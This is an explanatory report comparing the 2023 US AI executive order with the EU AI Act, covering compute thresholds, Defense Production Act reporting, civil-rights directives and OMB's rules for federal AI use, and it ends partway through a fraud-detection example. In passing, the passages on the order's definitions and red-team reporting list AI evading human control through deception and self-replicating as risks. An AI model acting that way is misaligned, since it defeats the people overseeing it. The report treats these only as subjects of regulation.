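# Fundamental rights and systemic risk in one instrument: the 2023 US AI order and the EU AI Act

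## The two instruments and the two aims they joined

US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the European Union adopted the AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in June 2024. Both are broad texts on artificial intelligence with two aims. They are meant to protect people from AI that discriminates against them or otherwise violates their rights, and to prevent large-scale harm from the most capable AI models, which a small number of companies train at great expense.

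President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued. The Act is still in force, but a 2026 amendment postponed most of its duties on rights just as its duties for the most capable models became enforceable. The Act's provisions on rights and on systemic risk may therefore not prove equally durable.

### Two aims, two sets of advocates

The first aim concerns particular uses of AI, such as when an employer uses software to sort job applications or a bank uses it to score borrowers. Even if the software is not advanced, someone can lose a job or a loan for a reason connected with race, sex or disability. These decisions are also hard to contest. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview points out that people often cannot find out why a system reached a decision, so a rejected applicant may be unable to tell whether they were treated unfairly.

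The second aim concerns what a model can do, whoever uses it. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined "dual-use foundation models" and gave three examples of their dangers: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. The nearest concept in the *EU AI Act* (2024) is "systemic risk", a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, with large effects on the EU market or on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

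Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Both instruments count it in floating-point operations, which they define in identical words. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and a developer can estimate training compute before testing the model, so the drafters used it as a rough proxy for capability.

Civil-rights organisations took up the first aim. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, in *AI Civil Rights Act*, campaigns for a bill of that name, arguing that AI tools already make decisions about housing, lending, jobs and healthcare, often from data that perpetuate past discrimination. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, in *NTIA Comments on Privacy, Equity, and Civil Rights*, urged regulators to use their existing powers under credit and housing statutes, but accepted that many cases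 need new protections. Support for the second aim came largely from AI researchers and some of the companies that build the models. In May 2023 hundreds of them signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Rights advocates could point to people whom software had already harmed, whereas safety advocates argued mostly from capabilities that models did not yet have. Some rights advocates thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms already happening. The remedies also differ, since checking for discrimination requires examining the employer or bank and the people affected, while a model can be checked for weapons knowledge on its own, preferably before its release.

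Drafters in 2023 nevertheless had practical reasons to join the two aims. In the United States, Congress had passed no general law on AI, and the White House wanted one approach for the whole federal government. An order of this kind consists largely of instructions to different agencies, so it can direct the Attorney General on discrimination without weakening its instructions to the Secretary of Commerce on model testing. In places the order merges the aims. For example, its definition of red-teaming, which is structured testing to find a system's flaws, covers discriminatory outputs as well as misuse.

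In the EU, the rules on fundamental rights came before those on systemic risk. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the EU's legislators were still working on the bill. A model that can write code, summarise CVs and answer medical questions has no single intended use. The legislators added rules for general-purpose models to the existing bill. A separate law would have required a new proposal.

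### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written directive from the president. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a report for the US Congress, explains that such an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's powers under the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated. Few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone.

A president can easily tell agencies how to use the powers they already have, but binding a private company generally takes a statute. The Defense Production Act is one such statute, and it lets the president require companies to put contracts for national defence first. Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic, and Biden's order relied on it to require AI developers to report on their most capable models.

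Courts can strike down an executive order that exceeds the president's authority. In 1952 President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it. Courts still usually apply the test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, under which presidential power is strongest where Congress has authorised the action, uncertain where Congress has been silent, and weakest where the action goes against Congress's will. An order that imposed new discrimination rules on private employers without a statute behind it would have fallen into the uncertain category at best.

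The AI order had further limits. The Federal Register text excludes independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, from the "agencies" it directs. It makes the order subject to existing law and to funding from Congress. Its last section also rules out any right enforceable in court against the government, so a person wronged by a federal agency's AI system could not sue under the order.

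An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but a successor can revoke it immediately, without anyone's approval, by signing another order, unless Congress has put it into a statute. Richards gives an example from labour policy. In April 1992 President George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post a notice that employees need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked that order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed the policy again in January 2009. All three reversals came within a month of an inauguration, and Trump revoked the AI order on the first day of his second term.

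### What an EU regulation is and who can change it

According to EUR-Lex's *European Union regulations*, an EU regulation is binding in its entirety and applies in every member state without national parliaments having to turn it into national law. Depending on its text, it can also create rights that individuals can invoke before national courts. The US order expressly created no such rights.

Several institutions must agree to change an EU law such as the AI Act, so no newly elected leader can end it with a signature. Under the procedure described in the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, makes a proposal. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, which represents the national governments, each examine the proposal and may amend it, and both must adopt the same text. Approval in the Council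 requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If Parliament and the Council fail to agree, the existing law stays in force.

The European Commission can change some non-essential elements of a law by itself through "delegated acts". One such power in the European Union's AI Act lets it amend the list of high-risk uses. It may add a use within the areas already listed if that use is at least as risky as those on the list. It may remove a use only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and the removal does not lower the overall level of protection, so the cost to companies is not enough to justify a removal.

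The procedure protects a law from sudden reversal much better than from change. According to the Council of the EU, more than 85% of laws made under it pass at the first reading or early in the second. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act passed under the same procedure.

*Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility* (Nizza, 2025) uses computer analysis to compare the vocabulary of the two legal forms. Terms such as "compliance", "provider" and "conformity" are frequent in the AI Act, whereas "policy", "promote" and "leadership" dominate the US orders. The comparison is of limited use here because its American texts are four orders that Trump issued in 2025. Nizza sets Biden's order aside as denser and more layered. Word counts also cannot show whom a text binds or who can repeal it.

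### Civil rights and fundamental rights

The rights that each instrument set out to protect have different legal sources. In the United States, the Constitution restrains discrimination by government, and Congress has extended the protection to private conduct one statute at a time. The textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* traces that growth from the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools to the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Fair Housing Act of 1968. Kristen Clarke, who headed the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division under Biden, named five laws that apply to bias in algorithms: the Fair Housing Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the Americans with Disabilities Act and two titles of the Civil Rights Act.

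Several of these laws allow claims of disparate impact, where a rule or tool burdens a protected group more than others even though nobody intended it. Such claims matter for software, where intent is hard to find. But the protections are in separate statutes on employment, credit, housing and disability, and the procedure for a claim can depend on the statute (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A tenant and a job applicant rejected by similar software may have to prove their cases differently.

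The statutes all apply regardless of the technology a company uses. A joint statement by US enforcement agencies, published by the Justice Department, gives two examples. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had confirmed that a lender cannot excuse a violation by claiming that its technology is too complex or too new, and the Civil Rights Division had told a federal court that the Fair Housing Act covers algorithmic screening of tenants. An executive order could therefore tell agencies to apply these laws to AI more vigorously, but it could not extend the laws.

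The EU has a single catalogue of rights, the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which became binding in December 2009. The European Commission describes it as having the same value as the EU's founding treaties, which puts it above ordinary legislation such as the AI Act. Its six titles run from dignity to justice and include newer rights such as data protection, so "fundamental rights" covers much more than discrimination. The Charter's ban on discrimination is also broad. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 21* reproduces the text, which prohibits discrimination on any ground "such as" those in a long list that includes genetic features, language, property, birth and political opinion.

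The Charter's weakness is that its provisions are not addressed to private employers or banks. Article 51, quoted in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Field of Application of the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (2021), addresses the provisions to EU bodies, and to member states only when they implement EU law. The EU needs ordinary legislation, such as the AI Act, to turn a Charter right into detailed duties for a company that sells or uses hiring software. If legislators postpone those duties, the Charter right remains, but the company has fewer rules to follow.

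### Timeline

The dates when the Act's prohibitions began to apply come from the European Commission and, for December 2026, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the dates on which the 2026 amendment was published and took effect.

- 21 April 2021: The Commission proposes the AI Act.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
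- 9 December 2023: Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reach a deal on the AI Act.
- 13 March 2024: The Parliament votes for the Act.
- 12 July 2024: The EU publishes the Act in its Official Journal.
- 1 August 2024: The Act enters into force.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- 2 February 2025: The Act's first eight prohibitions begin to apply.
- 10 July 2025: The Commission publishes the Code of Practice for general-purpose models.
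- 2 August 2025: The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- 19 November 2025: The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI, the first amendment of the Act.
- 24 July 2026: The EU publishes the amendment, dated 8 July.
- 27 July 2026: The amendment enters into force.
- 2 August 2026: The Commission's powers to enforce the duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
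- 2 December 2026: A ninth prohibition, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, begins to apply.

Most duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The original Act set them to start on 2 August 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, reports that they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

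### Three senses of "durable"

A law is durable in the first sense if it is still in force, meaning that nobody has revoked, repealed or annulled it. The order was revoked in January 2025, while the Act is still in force. This test is lenient for EU laws, because a regulation can enter into force long before its provisions apply. The Act's high-risk duties have been in force since August 2024, but nobody has had to comply with them yet.

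In the second sense, a law is durable if it has not been amended. The Act stopped being durable in this sense in July 2026. But an amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did some of both by postponing the high-risk duties and adding the ninth prohibition. It therefore matters which provision changed and whether the change strengthened or weakened the law.

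In the third and most demanding sense, a law is durable if an authority enforces it by demanding documents, ordering corrections or imposing fines. The duty must already apply, and the authority needs both the power and the will to act. The Commission has held that power over general-purpose models since August 2026, which makes those duties enforceable but doesn't show that it has enforced them. Enforcement can also outlast the text that called for it. The civil-rights statutes that Biden's order directed agencies to apply to AI did not depend on the order and stayed in force when Trump revoked it.

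## The US order's reporting duty for the most capable models

Most of Executive Order 14110 instructed federal agencies about their own work, but section 4.2 also affected private companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies developing or intending to develop the most capable AI models, and from anyone with enough computing hardware to train one.

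### Which models the duty covered

The duty covered "dual-use foundation models", which section 3(k) of the order, as published in the Federal Register, defines. Such a model learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means predicting missing parts of the data without human labels. It must have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and work in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order listed weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control as examples, so a model could also qualify through some other serious risk.

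The order applied to companies developing "potential" dual-use foundation models and used training compute to decide which models counted. It told Commerce to set the technical conditions, in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until Commerce did so, the duty covered:

- any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations;
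- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second and network links of over 100 gigabits per second.

The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one. It also covered models outside the definition in section 3(k), because a specialised model of DNA or proteins may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters and only a few uses.

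The cluster threshold roughly matched the general threshold for models. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs are slower than the theoretical maximum, and at 40% of that speed the same run would take about a month. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law-firm analysis from November 2023, cites a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip. At that speed, a cluster would need about 50,000 chips to reach the cluster threshold.

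### What companies had to report

Developers had to report on three subjects, and to keep their reports up to date:

- **Training:** any current or planned work to train or develop such a model, and the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting the training process from sophisticated attackers.
- **Model weights:** who owned and held the weights, and how the company protected them.
- **Red-team results:** how the model performed in relevant tests, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives.

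The weights are a model's trained parameters. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's controls, so their security mattered to the government as well as to the company.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: helping non-state actors with biological weapons, discovering and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

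Companies, individuals and other organisations that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report when a foreign person used their computers to train a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. The providers' foreign resellers would have to verify customers' identities. The order based these rules on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency over cyberattacks first declared in 2015.

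### The power to demand information

Biden based the developers' reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950, during the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Title I lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise defence contracts. Title III supports production through loans, purchases and other means. Title VII contains general provisions, including a power to obtain information from businesses.

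The order cited the Defense Production Act without naming a provision. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) identifies section 705, in Title VII, as the main basis for the reporting duty. The order's phrase "information, reports, or records" follows the wording of that section, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the first demand to companies as a survey under the Defense Production Act.

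Section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, gives the president broad power to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president can require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, as far as this is necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that the power includes studies of how well US industry can support national defence. The government must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it begins, and must make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data.

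Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine, which Congress set in 1992, is trivial for a company that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. The courts' powers matter more, because a judge can order a person to obey a subpoena and punish refusal as contempt. The next section of the Act also lets the president ask a court for an injunction.

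The Act also bars the government from publishing information that a company submits and asks to keep confidential, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Officials could therefore receive reports on the most capable models while the public learned almost nothing about them.

### The survey and the proposed rule

Commerce issued its first demand on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. That day, Raimondo said publicly that companies would have to tell the government whenever they trained a new large language model and share their safety data. But Bullock and colleagues found that, by July, the department had published almost nothing about what it was asking. Commerce's descriptions of the exercise also differed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute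 Providers* (2024) called it a "pilot survey", but the bureau's proposed rule, published two days later, called it mandatory.

That rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, would have turned the survey into a standing duty. Each quarter, a company would have had to email the Bureau if it had carried out a training run or acquired a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to do so within six months. The Bureau would then have sent detailed questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

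The proposal kept the general threshold for models but changed the others:

| | Order's interim threshold, 2023 | Proposed rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | Unchanged |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, excluding sparsity |
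| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | A single data centre | No such condition |

Sparsity lets a chip skip some calculations involving zeros, and manufacturers often include it in their advertised speeds. Nvidia's figure for the H100 halves without it, so a cluster would have needed about 100,000 of these chips to reach the proposed threshold. The faster network requirement also narrowed the rule, but dropping the single-site condition widened it, since a company could no longer avoid the duty by spreading a cluster across linked data centres.

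The Bureau's questions would also have covered "other information" about safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns. The proposal presented this as a requirement of the order, but section 4.2 contains no such item.

The duty would have affected few companies. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds, all well-resourced technology companies, and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. It cited an April 2024 survey of large models by the research group Epoch AI and wrote that the order's minimum compute threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The EU's threshold, 10^25, is a tenth as high.

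In September 2024, then, the general threshold applied mainly to models that companies were still training or planning. The Bureau's statement does not show whether any training run passed 10^26 operations before Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A company could have to report such a model even if it never released it, because the duty covered planned training.

The comment period on the proposal closed on 11 October 2024. Trump revoked the order, including its instruction to Commerce to require these reports, before Commerce had issued a final rule. Because a proposed rule is not binding, the quarterly duty never took effect under the order. The January 2024 survey is the only known mandatory request to companies under section 4.2.

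### Could a law on defence supply support AI reporting?

The legal dispute began soon after Biden signed the order. Morrison Foerster asked whether the Defense Production Act allows the president to require the disclosures. If so, Congress had authorised the duty, which placed it in the strongest of Justice Jackson's categories of presidential power. Otherwise, Biden needed another source of authority to bind private companies.

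Bullock and colleagues describe objections from Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists. One critic argued that the Defense Production Act "is about production… not restriction". Another objection was that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues consider both arguments legally dubious, and the wording of section 705 supports their view. The section does not require an emergency, and a company that has to report on a model can still produce it.

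A narrower but more serious objection is that section 705 covers only information that helps the government enforce or administer the Act. The Bureau has mostly used it to survey particular industries, as in a 2022 assessment of supply chains for information and communications technology. Before the order, its most recent assessment of the AI industry dated from 1994. Requiring quarterly reports on safety tests, with no end date, looks more like supervising an industry than studying it. However, section 705 expressly lets the president require reports by regulation, and it does not limit an inquiry to a single occasion.

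In the proposed rule, the Bureau tried to tie each part of the duty to defence supply. It argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to remain competitive. The government therefore had to know which companies were building such models and whether it should stimulate their development. It needed safety results because an unreliable model could cause a fatal accident in military use, and security information because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model. It also needed to prepare defence industries for adversaries who might use AI to develop weapons.

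The first three reasons fit the statute well because they concern whether military suppliers can obtain AI products and depend on them, which is close to what an industrial survey normally covers. The last fits less well because it concerns what an enemy could do with a model rather than whether American industry can supply one. But the Act's definition of national defence now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so the Bureau could reasonably argue that this reason fits too.

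Some critics saw that broad definition as the real problem. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* urged Congress to consider reforms before renewing the Act, warning that overuse could undermine it in a real crisis. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool of economic intervention. These arguments support narrowing the law, but they do not show that Biden exceeded it as it stood.

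The courts had not settled the question by July 2024, when Bullock and colleagues reported that nobody had sued. The proposed rule would have been an obvious target for a lawsuit, but Commerce had not finished it when the order ended.

### The Defense Production Act since the order

The information power comes from Congress, so it did not end with the order. But it depends on regular renewal, because most of the Act has an expiry date. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years. The more recent lapse ran from October to November 2025, after a six-year renewal expired. Congress then extended the Act to 30 January 2026 and later to 30 September 2026.

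A stopgap funding law then extended the Act to 11 December 2026, according to the bill text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 in August, the House passed it by 370 to 48 on 1 September, and it was signed the next day. In early December 2026 the Act was therefore in force, but it would expire within days unless Congress extended it again.

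The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a pending bill for a longer renewal of the Defense Production Act, to 30 September 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill. If the Act lapsed, the status of section 705 would be unclear. Its text preserves the president's power to obtain information for two years after the Act ends, but the Congressional Research Service does not list the section among the provisions exempt from expiry.

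The order also set a precedent for using the Defense Production Act on AI. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act to make the AI company Anthropic drop restrictions on how its Claude system could be used, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026). According to an analysis in Lawfare, Hegseth probably meant the power in Title I to compel companies, which is much more forceful than the information power that Biden had used. Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act did not cover AI at all, though a particular demand under the Act could still be unlawful.

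### What the duty did not require

Section 4.2 set no minimum level of safety for models. If a company's tests showed that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company had to report the result and any measures it had taken in response, but the section did not require it to fix the problem or delay the release. Commerce had no power under the section to approve or block a model. Until NIST issued its guidelines, a company had to report only the tests it had chosen to run.

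A duty to obtain approval would have needed a stronger legal basis. Bullock and colleagues think that a comprehensive licensing system for the most capable models would almost certainly require new legislation. In 2026, another Lawfare analysis considered whether a president could require the government to vet models before release. It quickly dismissed two of three possible statutes and concluded that only the Defense Production Act needed closer study.

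Companies also did not have to report on discrimination as such. The order's definition of red-teaming mentioned discriminatory outputs, so NIST's guidelines could have led companies to include some evidence of bias in their reports. But discrimination was not on the interim list of dangers or among the subjects the Bureau listed for its quarterly questions.

The choice of statute helps explain the omission. The Bureau could argue that a model's reliability or protection from theft affected military supply, but it would have struggled to say the same of a tool that unfairly rejected job applicants or tenants. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, noted that worries about societal harms such as algorithmic discrimination had helped drive the order, while section 4.2 took its authority from a Cold War defence law.

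## The US order's civil-rights directives

Sections 7, 8 and 10 of Biden's order contained most of its provisions on discrimination. They directed federal agencies to enforce and explain civil-rights law where AI was involved, and to control the risks of the government's own AI use. Unlike the order's reporting duty for the most capable models, they placed no duty directly on companies. Only the instructions about the government's own AI led to detailed binding rules.

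### Which agencies had to act

The order told some officials that they "shall" act and only "encouraged" others. The difference largely followed from the order's exclusion of independent regulatory agencies, which Congress set up to work at some distance from the president. They include the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises consumer lending, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The main provisions of section 7, as the Federal Register prints them, divide as follows:

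| Area | "Shall" | "Encouraged" |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | The Attorney General: support agencies in enforcing existing civil-rights laws, have the heads of federal civil-rights offices meet within 90 days, and report on AI in criminal justice within 365 days | Civil-rights heads at independent regulators: join the meeting |
| Public benefits | The health department: publish a plan on automated systems in state and local programmes within 180 days. The agriculture department: issue guidance on such systems within 180 days | – |
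| Hiring | The labour department: publish guidance for federal contractors within 365 days | – |
| Housing and credit | The housing department: issue guidance on tenant screening and online advertising within 180 days | The CFPB: issue guidance on the same subjects. The CFPB and FHFA: consider making the companies they regulate check underwriting models for bias |
| Disability | – | The Access Board, which sets accessibility standards: consult the public and advise on AI that uses biometric data, such as eye movements |

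Underwriting models help decide who gets a loan and at what price, but the order gave no regulator a firm instruction on lending decisions. The two bodies best placed to require tests of these models could choose whether to do so.

Some directives that used "shall" still required little. The Attorney General had to "consider" offering training to state and local investigators, and agencies had to "consider opportunities" to consult their own civil-rights offices when they designed or bought AI for benefits programmes. Officials could comply by considering these steps and deciding against them. The order also directed agencies to prevent unlawful discrimination from AI in federal benefits, but this directive did not apply to their civil and criminal enforcement powers.

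The instructions on public benefits were more substantive. States and localities run many programmes that the federal government pays for, and faulty software can cut off a family's income. The agriculture department's guidance had to cover when applicants could appeal to a human reviewer, and how auditors could examine and correct the logic behind an individual decision. The health department's plan had to address similar matters, including regular checks for unjust denials.

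Section 8, on consumers, patients, passengers and students, followed the same pattern. It required the health department to set up an AI task force within 90 days and, within a year, a programme to record clinical errors caused by AI, including harm through bias. It only encouraged independent regulators, "as they deem appropriate, to consider using their full range of authorities".

The reports and guidance with a 365-day deadline were due on 29 October 2024, a week before Trump won the presidential election. Any recommendation in the Attorney General's report would have had less than three months to take effect under Biden.

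### Existing law, applied to AI

An executive order could not extend the civil-rights statutes, so section 7 told the Attorney General to help agencies enforce "existing Federal laws". Landlords and lenders had the same legal duties after Biden signed the order as before. The order allowed that enforcing existing law might not be enough, at least in criminal justice, where it invited the Attorney General to recommend new legislation.

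The limits of the order's civil-rights directives are clearest in hiring. Section 7 called for guidance on discrimination only for federal contractors, companies that sell to the government. For employers in general, section 6 directed the labour department to write principles and best practices on AI at work, covering issues such as equity, job quality and surveillance. Other agencies then had to consider encouraging employers to adopt them. An employer without a federal contract could ignore both documents, though it still had to obey the Civil Rights Act.

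### The rules for the government's own AI

Section 10.1(b) gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management, 150 days to issue guidance on federal use of AI. OMB's director, Shalanda Young, issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), known as memorandum M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, the last day allowed. She told agencies to adopt minimum safeguards for AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it.

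AI counted as "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision or action about a particular person or entity. The decision or action also had to have a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on civil rights or privacy, on equal opportunities in fields such as housing and employment, or on access to critical government services. AI counted as "safety-impacting" if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

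An appendix listed 14 categories of use that agencies had to presume were rights-impacting and 14 that they had to presume were safety-impacting. The rights list included predicting crime, screening tenants, assessing asylum seekers and detecting student cheating. The safety list included controlling dams and power grids, and both lists included medical diagnosis.

The lists were broader than the definitions. A listed use was covered if it would "control or significantly influence" a decision, even if it was not a principal basis for one. For example, a risk score that investigators treated as one clue among many might influence them without being a principal basis for what they did. But each agency had to appoint a Chief AI Officer, who could exempt a use from the rules by finding, after a written risk assessment, that it did not meet the definition. The officer was also responsible for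 promoting AI in the agency, which gave them a reason to read the definition narrowly.

Nine minimum practices applied to both categories. Before using a system, an agency had to assess its likely effects, test it in realistic conditions and have the results reviewed by officials not directly involved in developing it. During use, it had to monitor the system, review its risks at least once a year, deal with new risks, train the operators, identify decisions that needed extra human oversight and describe the system publicly in plain language. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

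For rights-impacting AI, Young added six more:

- test whether the system performs significantly worse for some demographic groups, reduce harmful disparities, and stop using it for decisions if the agency cannot adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination;
- consult affected communities and take account of what they say;
- keep monitoring for discrimination after the system is in use;
- notify people when the AI leads to an adverse decision about them;
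- offer human review and a possible remedy to people who contest the outcome;
- let people choose a human alternative to the AI.

Several of these had qualifications. For instance, agencies had to provide human review and an alternative to the AI only "where practicable". The tests for disparities also depended on agencies knowing the race, age or other protected characteristics of the people in their data, which they often do not record. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its response to comments on a draft of the memorandum, reports that some commenters feared agencies would struggle to obtain this data, while others did not want the government to collect more of it. OMB settled on actions that agencies could take with data they already had, so some disparities were likely to go unnoticed.

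### Deadline, waivers and exemptions

Agencies had to comply by 1 December 2024. The draft had set 1 August, but OMB moved the date after many commenters called it too early. The full set of practices was mandatory for only the last 50 days of Biden's presidency. Trump revoked the order when he took office, and OMB rescinded and replaced the memorandum in 2025.

An agency that could not feasibly comply by the deadline could ask OMB for an extension of up to one year for a particular use. Waivers were easier to obtain because the agency's own Chief AI Officer could grant them without outside approval. The officer had to find in writing that a requirement would increase overall risks to rights or safety, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Some commenters wanted time limits on waivers or no waivers at all. OMB instead required agencies to report each waiver within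 30 days, confirm every year that it was still valid, and publish a summary with reasons as far as the law allowed.

OMB also refused to commit to penalties. Some commenters had asked it to make budget approvals depend on compliance, but it replied that neither the statutes nor the order specified such consequences. It rejected requests to ban particular uses, such as predictive policing and emotion recognition, and to adopt risk tiers like those in the EU's AI Act. It argued that risk depends heavily on context, so a use that is dangerous in one agency may be acceptable in another. That is a reasonable objection to a fixed list of bans, but OMB left the judgement to the agencies that wanted to use the systems.

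The widest exemption covered national security systems, which federal law defines to include systems used for intelligence or military command. Section 10.1(i) of the order excluded AI used as a component of such a system and left it to a separate National Security Memorandum, which was to set its own risk-management practices. Commenters feared that an agency might apply the label to a policing or immigration tool with only a slight connection to security. OMB answered that federal law limits the use of the label and that the order gave it no choice about the exemption. OMB was right about its own powers, but Biden had written the exemption into the order. The minimum practices also did not apply to the intelligence agencies, even for systems outside the national security category.

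### The two statutes behind the memorandum

M-24-10 was based on two Acts of Congress as well as the order. Both Acts appear in the notes to the U.S. Code section titled *Responsibility of Director*.

The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue a memorandum to every agency identifying best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory impact on groups protected by federal law. Agencies had to publish plans for following it. Congress gave OMB 270 days, until September 2021, but OMB issued the memorandum, M-24-10, two and a half years late. The Act also requires OMB to update the memorandum every two years for ten years.

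The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses and to publish them as far as practicable. It also requires OMB to develop a way to ensure that federal AI contracts protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The inventory and contract provisions expire in December 2027. The Act exempts the intelligence agencies from all its provisions and the Defense Department from the inventory requirement.

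Young's memorandum could bind more agencies than the order could, because both statutes it relied on define "agency" to include independent regulators. The CFPB could ignore Biden's encouragement to examine lenders' models, but it had to apply the minimum practices to any rights-impacting AI it used.

It is less clear whether the statutes also supported the memorandum's toughest rule, which required agencies to stop using AI that did not comply. One commenter doubted that OMB had the authority to impose it. OMB cited both Acts, including a clause in the 2022 Act on "any other issue or concern" relevant to the proper use and protection of government data, and its older power to set binding policy on information technology. The older power is a better basis for the rule, because the 2020 Act refers only to informing policies, recommending approaches and identifying best practices, which is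 weaker language than an order to stop using a system. Congress had required a memorandum that dealt with discrimination, but not the particular safeguards that Young chose, and a later director could choose weaker ones.

### A fraud-detection tool under the memorandum

Suppose a federal agency uses a model to score disability benefit claims for possible fraud and suspends payment when the score is high. Young listed detecting fraud against government services among the uses presumed to be rights-impacting. The agency's Chief AI Officer could not easily rebut that presumption, because a high score leads directly to a loss of income.

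The agency first has to document the tool's purpose and whether the training data suit it. If the data come from past investigations that concentrated on certain neighbourhoods, the model may be more likely to flag people who live there. An address can also be a proxy for race, so the agency should check whether the model could use it that way, even if the data do not record race.

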